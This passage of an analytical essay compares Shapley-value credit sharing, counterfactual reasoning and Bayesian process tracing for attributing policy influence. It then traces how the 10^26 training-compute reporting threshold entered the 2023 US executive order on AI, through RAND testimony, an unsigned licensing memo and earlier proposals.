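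The constraints remove the meaningless entry and separate A from B, but the new shares are hard to defend as credit. In C, the carriers get nothing for a clause that could not have passed without at least one of them, because the idea can join only after a carrier and so always completes the pair. In the last row of A, the person was essential to the clause and gets zero for the same reason. Kroupa and colleagues find it sensible in their own setting to give each dividend only to the players highest in the hierarchy, but here that would mean giving the idea credit for depending on other people.

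Refusing to go first can also raise a contributor's share. Suppose that in structure C the person could go first but refuses to. Stern and Tettenhorst work out the same case with gloves. One reasonable extension of Shapley's rule is to average over the four remaining orders, which gives 50 to the idea and 25 to each of the others, so the person's share rises from 16.7 to 25. Stern and Tettenhorst's own method, also a reasonable extension, gives 50 to the idea, 30 to the reluctant person and 20 to the institution.

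### Who counts as a player

The shares also depend on how the analyst divides the contributors into players. In structure A, if the analyst splits the institution into a think tank and its funder, both essential, there are four players with 25 each. The institutional share rises from 33.3 to 50 with no change in the facts. If the analyst instead counts ten essential members of staff separately, the institution gets ten of the twelve equal shares, or 83.3. In structure C, adding a third advocate who could have done the same job raises the idea's share from 66.7 to 75.

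Nuño Sempere's *Shapley values* (2019) found the same effect in an example about vaccination. An Indian state vaccinates 3 million people for $60 million, and a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that bring in another 500,000. With two players, the charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations, at $0.40 each. If the government is counted as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share falls to about 45,000, at $2.20 each. The charity still looks much cheaper than the government, whose cost is about $17 or $18 per vaccination either way. So regrouping the players can change their shares without changing the ranking, though Sempere showed this only for one set of invented numbers.

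An analyst could also decide that an idea is not a player, since nobody can pay or thank it. If the idea is treated as part of the background in structure C, either the person or the institution is enough for the clause, so each gets 50, three times as much as before. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), an essay against sharing out credit, objects to a similar distinction between people and machines. If a donor pays a person to deliver life-saving medicine, the donor has to share the credit, but if a robot delivers it, the donor keeps all the credit. The essay argues that it is absurd for the value of the donation to depend on this. The distinction is less absurd when dividing a prize, because a robot has no use for the money.

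### Sempere's case against counterfactuals

Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and they often judge a donation by its counterfactual impact. Sempere argued that they should maximise their Shapley value instead.

In his main example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good. Projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If both donors fund P, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, though the total is also 15. If one funds Q and the other funds R, each has an impact of 10 and the total is 20. Donors who compare their counterfactual impact will therefore prefer the worse outcome. Their Shapley values are higher for the better outcome, at 10 each compared with 7.5 each for funding P.

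Counterfactual impact can also understate a contribution. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so neither made a difference to whether it existed, but the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. Sempere applies the same reasoning to harm. If ten people each replicate GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and release it freely, and all the damage follows from the first release, then none of the ten has made any difference, but the Shapley value assigns each of them a tenth of the damage.

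The Shapley value can also divide credit when one funder's spending attracts another's, as funders' reports often claim. Suppose the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bed nets, and this leads the Gates Foundation to add $400,000 that it would otherwise have spent on something half as useful. Their counterfactual impacts are $1.2 million and $400,000, which add up to $1.6 million, more than the $1.4 million spent on nets. Their Shapley values are $1.1 million and $300,000, which add up to $1.4 million.

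These examples make a good case for using Shapley values in annual reports, but a weaker one for using them to choose projects. Alice does not control Bob, so her best choice depends on what he will do. If he is going to fund P regardless, she should fund P too, because the total will be 15 units if she does and 10 if she doesn't. If he is going to fund R, she should fund Q, because P would be left half-funded. Counterfactual reasoning gives the right answer in both cases. It can leave them both stuck on P, each correctly expecting the other to stay there, but talking to each other would fix that without any calculation of shares.

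### Guiding the next decision

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, argued against deciding by shares. He rejected the "share-of-the-total view", which gives each participant a fraction of a joint benefit. In one case, four people can together save a hundred lives, but the mission fails if any of them stays away. One of the four could instead save fifty other people alone. An equal share of the joint mission is 25 lives, so a person who maximised their share would leave, and fifty more people would die than if they had stayed.

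The Shapley value handles this example correctly because it takes account of what the fourth rescuer could do alone. Any coalition that includes this rescuer is worth at least 50, and all four together are worth 100. The rescuer's Shapley value is therefore 50 plus a quarter of the remaining 50, or 62.5, which is more than the 50 they would get credit for by leaving. Parfit's argument refutes equal division, but a different case is needed to refute the Shapley value.

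That case arises when the others have already acted. If Bob has already paid his $1,000 to P and cannot get it back, an even split still gives Alice 7.5 for completing P and 10 for funding Q. Following the larger number would leave the world 5 units worse off. The discussion under *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, an essay that defends Shapley values, raises this problem and suggests counting only people whose decisions are still open. Bob's payment is then treated as given, Alice is the only player, and her Shapley value is 15. This equals her counterfactual impact, so the repair works by making the Shapley value the same as counterfactual impact.

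Defenders reply that decisions are seldom final. A large funder gives every year, and other funders adjust to what it did last time, so its decision is never really the last one. They are right that Bob's behavior shouldn't be treated as fixed. But a careful counterfactual estimate would already include his future reactions, and a Shapley value includes them only if somebody puts them into v.

### Rewarding redundant work

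Suppose that in structure B, a second think tank writes another memo when the clause is already certain to pass. Including it in the game gives all four players 25 each. The second think tank gets a quarter of the credit despite changing nothing, and the earlier contributors lose some of theirs.

The defence is that work which looks redundant afterwards may have been good insurance beforehand. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* makes this point with COVID-19 vaccines. Suppose three teams each have an independent 50% chance of success. If each assumes that the other two will go ahead, it counts only the 12.5% chance that it alone succeeds as its contribution. These contributions add up to 37.5%, although the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%. Teams reasoning this way might all give up on a vaccine well worth having. The Shapley value instead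 gives each team a third of the 87.5%, or about 29%.

A commenter replied that 12.5% is the right figure for a team that knows the others will go ahead, but the wrong one if the others might drop out for the same reason. The commenter also gave a case where using Shapley values leads to too much work. Suppose success is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2. The expected net value is 2 with one team or two, but only 1 with three. With three teams, each has a Shapley value of 1/3, so all three will join if each team joins whenever its Shapley value is positive. The third team's counterfactual impact, given the other two, is −1, which correctly implies that it should stay out.

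Another commenter replied that the teams should compare the return on their money with what it could earn elsewhere, rather than with doing nothing. This helps if they have somewhere better to spend it. But the three teams are identical, so symmetry gives them identical shares, and they would have to talk to each other to choose which one should leave.

Sempere's example of ten people who release GPT-2 is harder for defenders of counterfactual reasoning to handle, since each person can truthfully say that the damage would have happened anyway. But Parfit offers a way to criticise them without using shares. He also held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself.

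Much of this dispute comes from using one number both to share credit and to decide what to do. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* criticises the philosopher Leif Wenar for asking whether a donor deserves all the credit for saving a child. A commenter on the essay responded that Wenar was asking how to share credit, while Parfit was asking what to do. The Shapley value is a reasonable answer to Wenar's question if people accept the axioms and the list of players. A funder choosing its next grant faces Parfit's question and should estimate what the grant would change.

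### The missing rows

Even as a way to share credit, the Shapley value needs facts that evaluators seldom have. Côté and Steuwer accept it as the right measure in principle for benefits that come all at once, but point out that it requires knowing what hypothetical coalitions would have produced. Their example is the end of oppressive customs, which can collapse once enough people stop following them. Footbinding in China lasted a thousand years, then ended within a generation. Campaigners could not have known beforehand how many families had to stop, and no other country had practised footbinding, so they had no comparison.

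Three channels make eight coalitions. The empty one has a value of zero by definition, and the one with all three channels is what actually happened, which leaves six to estimate. The but-for test needs only the three with one channel missing. The Shapley value also needs the three in which a channel acts alone, such as the idea with no people or institutions to spread it, and these are furthest from anything that happened. With ten contributors, the but-for test needs ten hypothetical cases and the Shapley value needs 1,022. Computer scientists can approximate the Shapley value by sampling some of the orders in which contributors could join, but someone still has to estimate the value of each coalition in the sample.

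An analyst who is unsure which structure is right can average over those that fit the evidence. If A, B and C are equally likely, the idea's expected share is (33.3 + 33.3 + 66.7)/3, or 44.4, and the person and the institution get 27.8 each. The range is more informative than the average. The idea's share runs from 33.3 to 66.7, and the other two run from 16.7 to 33.3 each. If the analyst can rule out C, every share is 33.3, whether the clause is a case of A or B. Distinguishing A from B would still show a funder whether losing the think tank would have made any difference.

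## Process tracing: testing a causal story against its traces

Every method so far requires finding out what happened, including whether the aide opened the memo. Process tracing is a way to do that in a single case. The analyst writes down rival causal stories, works out which traces each would have left, and checks which of those traces exist.

*Process-Tracing Methods in Program Evaluation* (Beach and Raimondo, 2025) demonstrates the method on a study by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group. The evaluators wanted to know whether the Bank's diagnostic report on the economy of a middle-income country (left anonymous because the subject is sensitive) had influenced the government's reform plans. Like a think tank's memo, the report could have influenced the plans through its ideas, the officials who discussed it with the government, or the Bank's standing.

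### From outcome to evidence

In the invented case, the steps would look like this:

1. State the outcome narrowly. "The bill requires companies to report safety tests within 45 days" is traceable, while "the legislature took AI seriously" is not.
2. Write out the rival hypotheses. The aide may have worked from the researcher's memo, written the clause from her own reading, or taken it from a company's lobbyist.
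3. List the traces that each hypothesis would leave, preferably before looking for them.
4. Collect the evidence, and note which records are missing.
5. Update confidence in each hypothesis. If none fits, revise the story and test the new version on fresh evidence.

Beach and Raimondo advise breaking each story into actors, actions and reasons. The aide opens the memo because she used to work with the researcher. She copies the text because it solves a drafting problem, and her boss approves it because the boss trusts the think tank. Those three reasons correspond to a person, an idea and an institution, so checking each reason separately gives evidence about that channel. This takes a lot of work, and Beach and Raimondo suggest concentrating on the few episodes where something could have blocked the result.

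### The four tests

Some traces are stronger evidence than others. In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four kinds of test based on two probabilities: the chance of finding the trace if the hypothesis is true, and the chance of finding it if the hypothesis is false. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. The table shows the tests applied to the hypothesis that the aide used the memo, starting from 50% confidence. All the numbers are invented.

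| Test | Example of a trace | Chance if true | Chance if false | Confidence if found | Confidence if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The aide and the researcher attended the same conference | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | The office's log shows the memo arriving before the first draft | 0.95 | 0.6 | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun | An unusual phrase appears in both memo and law | 0.4 | 0.02 | 95% | 38% |
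| Doubly decisive | The draft's edit history shows text pasted from the memo | 0.95 | 0.02 | 98% | 5% |

Failing a hoop test seriously weakens a hypothesis, but passing one proves little, because a memo can arrive on time and still go unread. A smoking gun, such as a phrase copied from the memo, is strong evidence if found, but its absence means little because aides often reword what they borrow. Beach and Raimondo call these two kinds of evidence "need to find" and "love to find". Doubly decisive evidence is both, but BetterEvaluation, an online resource for evaluators, warns that it is rarely available in practice.

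The boundaries between the four tests are arbitrary. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, would drop the categories and estimate the likelihoods directly, since evidence can have any strength. They point to a published illustration of a smoking gun with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05, which give a likelihood ratio of only 4. They consider that too weak to be called a smoking gun.

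### From a matching phrase to 95%

The percentages in the table come from Bayes' rule, which in its simplest form is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The two hypotheses start at even odds, or 1 to 1. The matching phrase has a probability of 0.4 if the aide used the memo and 0.02 if she did not, so the ratio is 0.4/0.02 = 20. Finding the phrase raises the odds to 20 to 1, so the probability that she used the memo is 20/21, or about 95%.

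The starting odds matter too. If ten similar memos were circulating and the analyst gave this one only a 10% chance of being the source, the evidence would raise the odds from 1:9 to 20:9, a probability of 69%.

Fairfield and Charman prefer to measure the weight of evidence in decibels, as 10 times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so that weights add instead of multiplying. They suggest calling evidence decisive at about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000. The matching phrase has a ratio of 20, or 13 decibels, so by their standard it is good evidence but well short of decisive.

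They apply the scale to Chile's 2005 repeal of a tax subsidy that benefited the rich. Fairfield's explanation was that the president had publicly challenged the right-wing opposition over inequality during an election campaign, and refusing would have been too politically damaging for the opposition. One rival explanation was that Chile's party system encourages consensus. Another was that the opposition's wealthy supporters no longer owned many assets that qualified for the subsidy.

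Government insiders said they had considered repealing the subsidy in several earlier reforms and had dropped the idea each time because the right resisted. Fairfield and Charman give this 30 decibels against the party-system explanation, since the party system had not changed in the meantime. They give it only 3 against the explanation about assets, a ratio of about 2, because falling asset holdings could also explain why the right resisted earlier and then gave way. A finance official and the former president also credited the public challenge. Fairfield and Charman give that testimony only 10 decibels against each rival, because both men had reasons to tell a flattering story even if it was false. Together, the two pieces of evidence favour Fairfield's explanation by a factor of 10,000 over the party-system explanation and about 20 over the explanation about assets.

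### When both texts have a common source

The same evidence can therefore be strong against one rival explanation and weak against another. Fairfield and Charman give the example of a suspect's glove at a murder scene. If the only other suspect is a stranger, the glove is hard to explain unless its owner is guilty. If the other suspect is the owner's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it, the glove is much weaker evidence of the owner's guilt.

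A common source also weakens the evidence from the matching phrase. Suppose the analyst finds that the researcher borrowed the phrase from an older university paper. The aide might have borrowed it from there too. If she worked from the paper instead of the memo, the probability of the phrase is 0.4, the same as if she had used the memo. If she wrote independently, it is still 0.02. The ratio therefore depends on how likely she is to have used the paper if she did not use the memo.

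| Chance that she used the paper, if not the memo | Probability of the phrase if she did not use the memo | Likelihood ratio | Confidence that she used the memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02 | 20 | 95% |
| 10% | 0.058 | 6.9 | 87% |
| 25% | 0.115 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 50% | 0.21 | 1.9 | 66% |
| 100% | 0.4 | 1 | 50% |

Even a 10% chance cuts the ratio by about two thirds. Finding a second phrase that appears in all three texts would hardly help. Suppose an aide who is copying from a text has a 0.8 chance of keeping any other phrase in it. In the 50% row, the first match already makes it very likely that she was copying from either the memo or the paper, and both contain the second phrase, so the second match has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.05. An analyst who treated the two matches as independent and multiplied 20 by 20 would claim more than 99% confidence.

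A difference between the memo and the paper is much more useful. If the paper proposed a 30-day deadline, the memo changed it to 45 and the law also sets 45, the aide cannot have got the number from the paper. The probability of finding this detail in the law is 0.5 if she used the memo and 0.05 if she did not, a ratio of 10. In the 50% row, it would raise confidence from 66% back to 95%.

Knowing that the aide used the memo does not settle its counterfactual impact. IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a toolkit guide from a development research institute, states that the method can show how a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate an intervention's net effect. If a university group's memo was due to arrive on Thursday, the analyst also has to trace that backup, for example by checking whether the aide had ever accepted text from the group.

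### Which traces point to which channel

Ideas, people and institutions tend to leave different traces, though each trace has other possible explanations.

| Channel | Typical traces | What else could explain them |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Copied wording, numbers or unusual combinations of proposals | A common source, or a drafter who reached the same answer independently |
| People | Presence at the drafting, meeting logs, comments on drafts | The person attended but changed nothing |
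| Institutions | Formal requests, contracts, invitations to testify | The officials wanted support for a decision they had already made |

In the World Bank case, the evaluators found traces of all three. The country's final reform document contained ideas and wording from the Bank's report, and the evaluators checked other reports to see whether these could have come from elsewhere. Bank officials described cultivating supporters inside the government and meeting experts from a domestic think tank once a month. The Bank had written its report because the national authorities asked for one.

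An idea about how to measure wealth helped to produce that request, even though the request looks like evidence of institutional influence. The Bank publishes international comparisons of national wealth, and the country ranked unexpectedly well against its neighbours when the figures included intangible capital, such as skills and institutions. This ranking prompted the authorities to start talking to the Bank. The idea got attention partly because the Bank manages the data. The traces can show this sequence, but not how much the idea and the institution each contributed.

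Dates often help more than the traces themselves. If the wording was already in a draft before the researcher first met the aide, their contact cannot explain it. If the government hired the think tank before the proposal existed, the proposal's merits cannot be the reason. A round number such as 10^26 is weaker evidence of copying than an unusual one, because two drafters could easily choose it independently.

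### When several hypotheses are true at once

Bayes' rule compares hypotheses that exclude one another, but the three channels can operate together. The aide may have both copied the memo and trusted its author. In *2019 Addendum*, an update to his guide to process tracing, Collier (2019) credits the political scientist Sherry Zaks with showing that rival explanations can also coincide, agree with or include one another. The World Bank evaluators first treated the Bank's talks with officials and its work with the domestic think tank as competing explanations, then concluded that the two had reinforced each other.

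Bayes' rule is only a rearrangement of the product rule of probability (Bennett, Charman and Fairfield 2021, *Understanding Bayesianism*), so the analyst has to change the hypotheses rather than the rule. Fairfield and Charman suggest a graded list, such as "mainly the first cause", "both, but mostly the first" and "both about equally", though they admit that it is hard to say where one grade ends and the next begins. Ideas, people and institutions raise a worse problem, because "mostly the idea" is a claim about shares, and such a claim has no clear meaning when all three channels were necessary.

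Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, prefers hypotheses that contain the same causes but combine them differently. For example, an engine needs fuel, oxygen, spark and compression, and a mechanic can compare "a dirty spark plug and a clogged fuel line" with "a clogged fuel line alone". Structures A, B and C from the earlier sections are hypotheses of this kind because they combine the same three channels in different ways. A clause needed all three channels under A, any one of them under B, and the idea plus either of the other two under C, so only one of the structures can be true of a given clause.

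Failed attempts are especially useful for telling the structures apart. Suppose the researcher had sent the aide the same text a year earlier, before joining the think tank, and the boss had struck it out. That rejection would be expected under A, because the institution was missing, but surprising under B or C. If the three structures were equally likely beforehand, and the rejection had a probability of 0.6 under A and 0.1 under each of the others, the probability of A would rise to 75% and those of B and C would fall to 12.5% each. One rejected draft can therefore help distinguish A from B, which the Shapley value cannot do. The analyst would have to check that nothing else had changed during the year, such as the boss's opinion of AI.

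### Missing and secret records

The World Bank evaluators never managed to interview the national officials who had dealt with the Bank. The domestic think tank answered the evaluators' written questions with a brief, mostly vague statement, and Bank staff could no longer recall the details of meetings held years earlier. At first, some evidence suggested that the think tank's ideas had mattered more than the Bank's.

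The evaluators then compared successive drafts. Many of the ideas were missing from the think tank's earlier documents but appeared in early drafts of the Bank's report and then in the think tank's later report. The evaluators concluded that the Bank had influenced the think tank, and that the Bank's report had "very probably" contributed to the reforms. The order of the drafts is good evidence, although both sides could have got the same ideas from a conversation that neither wrote down. The evaluators also work for the Bank, and they chose the case because it looked like a success, so it doesn't show how often such reports succeed.

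This revision needs particular care because it rescues the original claim. The *Process tracing briefing* from TASO, a British centre for evidence on higher education, advises that the more an analyst changes a hypothesis, the more important it is to test new predictions from it. Comparing the drafts tested such a prediction.

A missing record counts against a hypothesis only if the analyst would expect to find that record were the hypothesis true. TASO borrows the example of feeling for change in a pocket, where finding nothing is strong evidence that the pocket is empty. A gap in a government office's meeting log may be weaker evidence, because the office may not log every meeting. If the analyst initially puts the probability of a meeting at 50%, finding no entry lowers it to 9% if the office logs 90% of its meetings, but only to 44% if it logs 20%.

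Memos and drafts usually survive, while phone calls and corridor conversations usually leave no record, so an analyst who simply counts traces will tend to give ideas too much credit and people too little. The analyst could also give institutions too little credit if contracts and formal requests stay confidential after the law's text becomes public.

### How far to trust the numbers

The 0.4 and 0.02 in the memo example are invented, and in a real case they would still be somebody's judgement. If they were 0.2 and 0.05, the same matching phrase would justify 80% confidence rather than 95%. Fairfield and Charman concede that social scientists have no clear procedure for turning complicated qualitative evidence into precise probabilities. Bennett would like to test whether groups estimate these probabilities better than individuals do, but notes that there are no "true" likelihood ratios to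 check the estimates against.

Zaks (2020) argues in *Updating Bayesian(s)* that the Bayesian version of process tracing, as it stood at the time, introduced more bias than it corrected. Bennett and colleagues replied that she had misunderstood the method, including what it requires of rival hypotheses and how it handles more than two of them. Supporters of the method also see a limited role for formal calculation. Bennett says he knows of nobody who has recommended formally analysing every piece of evidence in a case. He expects most researchers to use Bayesian reasoning informally, or to calculate only for one or a few pieces of evidence. Fairfield and Charman's Bayesian analysis of the Chilean reform took up more space than Fairfield's original article, which also covered three other cases. Beach and Raimondo recommend that final reports generally use phrases such as "very probably" instead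 of numbers.

Supporters disagree about how much the calculations help when the evidence is mixed. In a review published alongside Bennett's, Alan Jacobs argues that formal analysis is most useful here, because informal methods have no principled way to weigh conflicting evidence. Fairfield and Charman expect only moderate gains, since small changes in the invented numbers can reverse the result. Suppose two traces favour the memo by ratios of 3 and 2, and a third counts against it by a factor of 5. The combined ratio is 1.2, which gives a probability of 55% if the odds started even. If the third factor is 10 instead, the probability falls to 38%.

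Fairfield and Charman see more value in using the numbers to locate a disagreement. If one analyst gives the matching phrase a ratio of 20 and another gives it 2, they can compare the probabilities behind each ratio and may discover that the second analyst suspects a common source. They can then look for an older text that contains the phrase.

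## Where the US 10^26 threshold came from

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence on 30 October 2023. In section 4.2, he told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing large general-purpose models that could endanger national security or public health (Federal Register, 2023). Until the Secretary set a fuller definition, the requirement would cover any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

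Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Biden imposed these requirements under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. The order lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

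The clause makes reports compulsory, uses the Defense Production Act, and sets the trigger at 10^26. Each of these choices has to be traced separately, because a drafter could have taken one from a think tank's memo and another from somewhere else.

### Five texts in six months

| Date (2023) | Text | Trigger for models | Trigger for computing clusters | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 April | Matheny of RAND, Senate testimony | 10^27 "bit operations"; 100 billion parameters | 1,000 AI chips | Reports under the Defense Production Act |
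| April or later | Unsigned licensing memo | 10^27 "bit operations"; 100 billion parameters | 1,000 chips | Tracking under the same Act, plus licences |
| 22 June | Matheny, House testimony | 10^26 operations; 100 billion parameters | 1,000 AI chips | Reports, with no law named |
| 19 September | Alstott of RAND, Senate testimony | 10^26 operations | 10,000 advanced AI chips | Security duties and independent assessment for models; reports for clusters |
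| 30 October | Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10^20 operations per second | Reports under the Defense Production Act |

Jason Matheny testified to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee in April 2023, while he was running RAND. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny 2023), he proposed using the Act to make companies report large clusters, training runs and trained models. He gave his numbers in brackets as examples and did not argue for them.

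Two months later, Matheny gave the House science committee nearly the same list. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023) kept the figures for chips and parameters, left out the Defense Production Act, and changed the figure for training runs to 10^26 operations. Anyone following AI policy could have taken the new figure from his testimony. The official record of the hearing, the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists the heads of the AI company Hugging Face and the think tank CSET among the other witnesses.

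In September Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist at RAND, suggested a more demanding use of the number in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023). Developers training models above 10^26 operations would have to guard them against theft and submit them to independent assessment. He described the threshold as "several times larger than any AI system made before".

The change between April and June looks like a tenfold cut, but it may only have been a change of unit. Matheny did not define a bit operation. One plausible reading is that each arithmetic operation counts once for every bit in the numbers it handles. American export controls on AI chips, issued in October 2022, measured processing power in a similar way, by multiplying operations per second by bit length. Developers in 2023 trained mostly with 16-bit numbers, and some were moving to 8-bit ones. On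 that reading:

- At 8 bits per operation, 10^27 ÷ 8 = 1.25 × 10^26 operations.
- At 16 bits per operation, 10^27 ÷ 16 = 6.25 × 10^25 operations.

Both are close to 10^26, so Matheny may have restated his April threshold in a more familiar unit and rounded it. This inference fails if he meant the individual logical steps inside a chip, since multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes hundreds of them.

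### The unsigned memo

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements* is a policy memo with no author or date. It contains all three of Matheny's April numbers and cites the same legal authority by its US Code section (50 USC 4555, part of the Defense Production Act). This version dates from April 2023 or later, because it cites material published that month, and it could have been written shortly before or after his testimony.

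The memo explains what the testimonies leave out. It describes 10^27 bit operations as "just beyond the current frontier" and says such a training run would cost more than $10 million. It also calls the use of the Act to collect information about AI "novel, though credible". According to the memo, the government could use this authority to track AI hardware and perhaps training, but licensing would need other powers. The executive order went about as far as the memo said the Act allowed, requiring reports but no licences.

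One sentence in the memo lists the same dangers in the same order as Alstott's September testimony, from bioweapons to "progressively more general intelligence, and other threats not yet conceived". Two people are very unlikely to have written that list independently, so the memo is very likely connected to RAND. Alstott may have written the memo, borrowed from a colleague who did, or used a text that somebody outside RAND had sent him. The match does not show who wrote the memo or whether anyone in the White House read it.

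### What the drafters changed

The order's reporting duties have the same structure as Matheny's April proposal. He wanted reports on clusters, training runs and trained models. Section 4.2 of the order covers clusters, training activities and the possession of model weights, and adds test results. The wording differs, though, and the order's central term, "dual-use foundation model", appears in none of the RAND testimonies or the memo.

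One apparent match in wording proves little, because the wording in both documents could have come from the Act itself. The memo notes that the Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, and section 4.2 also mentions national defence and critical infrastructure together.

The thresholds for clusters differ much more. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2024) assumed that an H100, then Nvidia's latest AI chip, can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at 8-bit precision. At that rate, the order's limit of 10^20 operations per second corresponds to about 50,000 chips, fifty times Matheny's example and five times Alstott's.

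| Cluster | Time needed to perform 10^26 operations at 40% efficiency |
|---|---|
| 1,000 H100 chips (Matheny's example) | About 4 years |
| 10,000 H100 chips (Alstott's example) | About 145 days |
| 50,000 H100 chips (roughly the order's limit) | About 29 days |

Matheny's examples are poorly matched, but the order's two thresholds are consistent with each other, since a cluster just large enough to report could train a reportable model in about a month. Someone with technical knowledge probably reworked the cluster figure after June, but that person could have worked at the White House, the Commerce Department, a company or RAND.

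The lower threshold for biological models, 10^23, is also missing from RAND's public texts. The memo's author had suggested dealing with data useful for designing bioweapons "as a separate effort". A drafter working only from the RAND testimonies could not have written section 4.2.

### Older versions of the idea

For several years, people had been discussing training compute as something governments could monitor. In *AI and Compute* (2018), OpenAI found that the computing power used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012. Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) that governments should measure AI systems themselves rather than rely on companies to do it. In March 2023, Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* described how a government could check that developers were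 obeying limits on large training runs, partly by having AI chips keep records of the models they trained.

In April 2023 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy published twelve policy ideas that he tentatively favoured. They included tracking advanced chips, licensing large clusters and the development of the most capable ("frontier") models, requiring security and independent testing, and controlling exports of models trained above a compute threshold. His example of a threshold was the compute $1 billion could buy. At Clark's later prices that is over 10^27 operations, about fourteen times the figure in the order.

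Muehlhauser wrote that "None of these ideas are original to me" and that experts had begun drafting details for most of them. The licensing memo fits that description, though nothing shows that he had it in mind. His list overlaps heavily with Alstott's later recommendations. Open Philanthropy funded RAND's work on AI, so the overlap could reflect a funder's influence, but Muehlhauser's disclaimer suggests that both men drew on ideas already in circulation.

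Companies also made proposals in May 2023. Microsoft called for licensing the developers of highly capable models. Three of OpenAI's leaders proposed an international authority to inspect projects above some threshold of capability or computing power, but they didn't give a figure.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023 by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, offered 10^26 FLOP as an example of a threshold for identifying potentially dangerous models. It came out two weeks after Matheny's House testimony, and its authors included Whittlestone, Shavit and staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. That same month, the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies. These applied to models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, which the document illustrated with GPT-4 and other existing models. So by July officials had already decided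 to aim at the next generation of models, but they had defined it by comparison with existing products, without a number.

### RAND's part in the drafting

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in preparing the order. According to a letter from Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, Politico found that a senior information scientist at RAND and some colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4. Cruz also wrote that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help with the drafting a few days before Biden signed the order, and that a RAND spokesperson later described that help as initial recommendations for some provisions.

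Cruz opposed the order and thought the spokesperson was playing down RAND's role. But both descriptions can be true, since an initial recommendation can take the form of several pages of draft text. After critical press coverage, RAND had good reason to minimise its part, so its admission that it made recommendations is strong evidence that it did at least that. Matheny's earlier remark is harder to interpret, because the head of a research organisation usually benefits from seeming influential, and "helped with the drafting" could mean almost anything from commenting on a paragraph to writing all of section 4.

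Cruz went further, claiming that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations in Alstott's testimony. Readers can compare each recommendation with the order's text. The passages on gene synthesis are in section 4.4, which AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) reproduces in plain text.

| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did | Match |
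|---|---|---|
| Large clusters must report to the government, have adequate cybersecurity and check customers who run very large computations | Required reports on clusters; planned checks on foreign customers of cloud companies | Partial |
| Developers of models above 10^26 operations must protect them from theft | Required developers to report their protections, without setting a minimum | Partial |
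| Independent assessors must review these models before training and release, and unsafe models could be held back | Required developers to report red-team results; section 4.2 gave nobody power to hold a model back | Weak |
| A safe harbour lets companies and government share safety problems | Nothing of this kind in sections 4.1 to 4.4 | None there |
| Gene-synthesis companies and makers of synthesis devices must check their customers | Set up a framework to encourage screening, including of customers, and made it a condition of federal research funding | Partial |
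| Anyone synthesising genetic material over a set length, such as 50 base pairs, must screen it for danger | Used the same framework and funding condition, with no set length | Partial |

Cruz was roughly right about the topics, since the order deals with at least five of the six, but he was wrong about the recommendations themselves. Alstott wanted binding duties and outside review, whereas for AI models the order mostly required companies to tell the government what they were already doing.

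The combination of topics is still suggestive, because a drafter starting from nothing might not have put chip clusters, model theft and gene synthesis in the same part of an order. But section 4.4 refers to existing government guidance on gene synthesis, so officials didn't need Alstott to tell them about it.

The dates also weaken Alstott's testimony as evidence of influence. He testified less than six weeks before Biden signed the order, when drafting was probably well advanced. If he was the senior information scientist in Politico's report, or was working alongside them, he may already have been discussing the same ideas privately with the White House. The testimony and the order would then be similar because both came from those discussions. Matheny's two testimonies are better evidence because they came earlier.

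### Four explanations

There are four main explanations of how the threshold got into the order:

- The drafters used RAND's text.
- Officials already believed in governing AI through computing power and chose the threshold themselves.
- AI companies' proposals drove the choice.
- Any drafter would have picked a round number just above the largest existing model.

The explanation that starts with RAND's text passes the basic timing test from the section on process tracing, since the legal route was public six months before the order and the number four months before. The legal route is its best support, because even the memo's author, who favoured that route, called it novel, and the order used it to collect the kinds of information that Matheny had listed. This match too has another possible explanation. A White House lawyer who wanted to compel companies to report without waiting for Congress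 had few laws to choose from and might have reached the Act without help.

The matching number is weaker evidence because 10^26 is such a round number. It is the next power of ten above GPT-4's training compute, which outside estimates put at about 2 × 10^25 operations.

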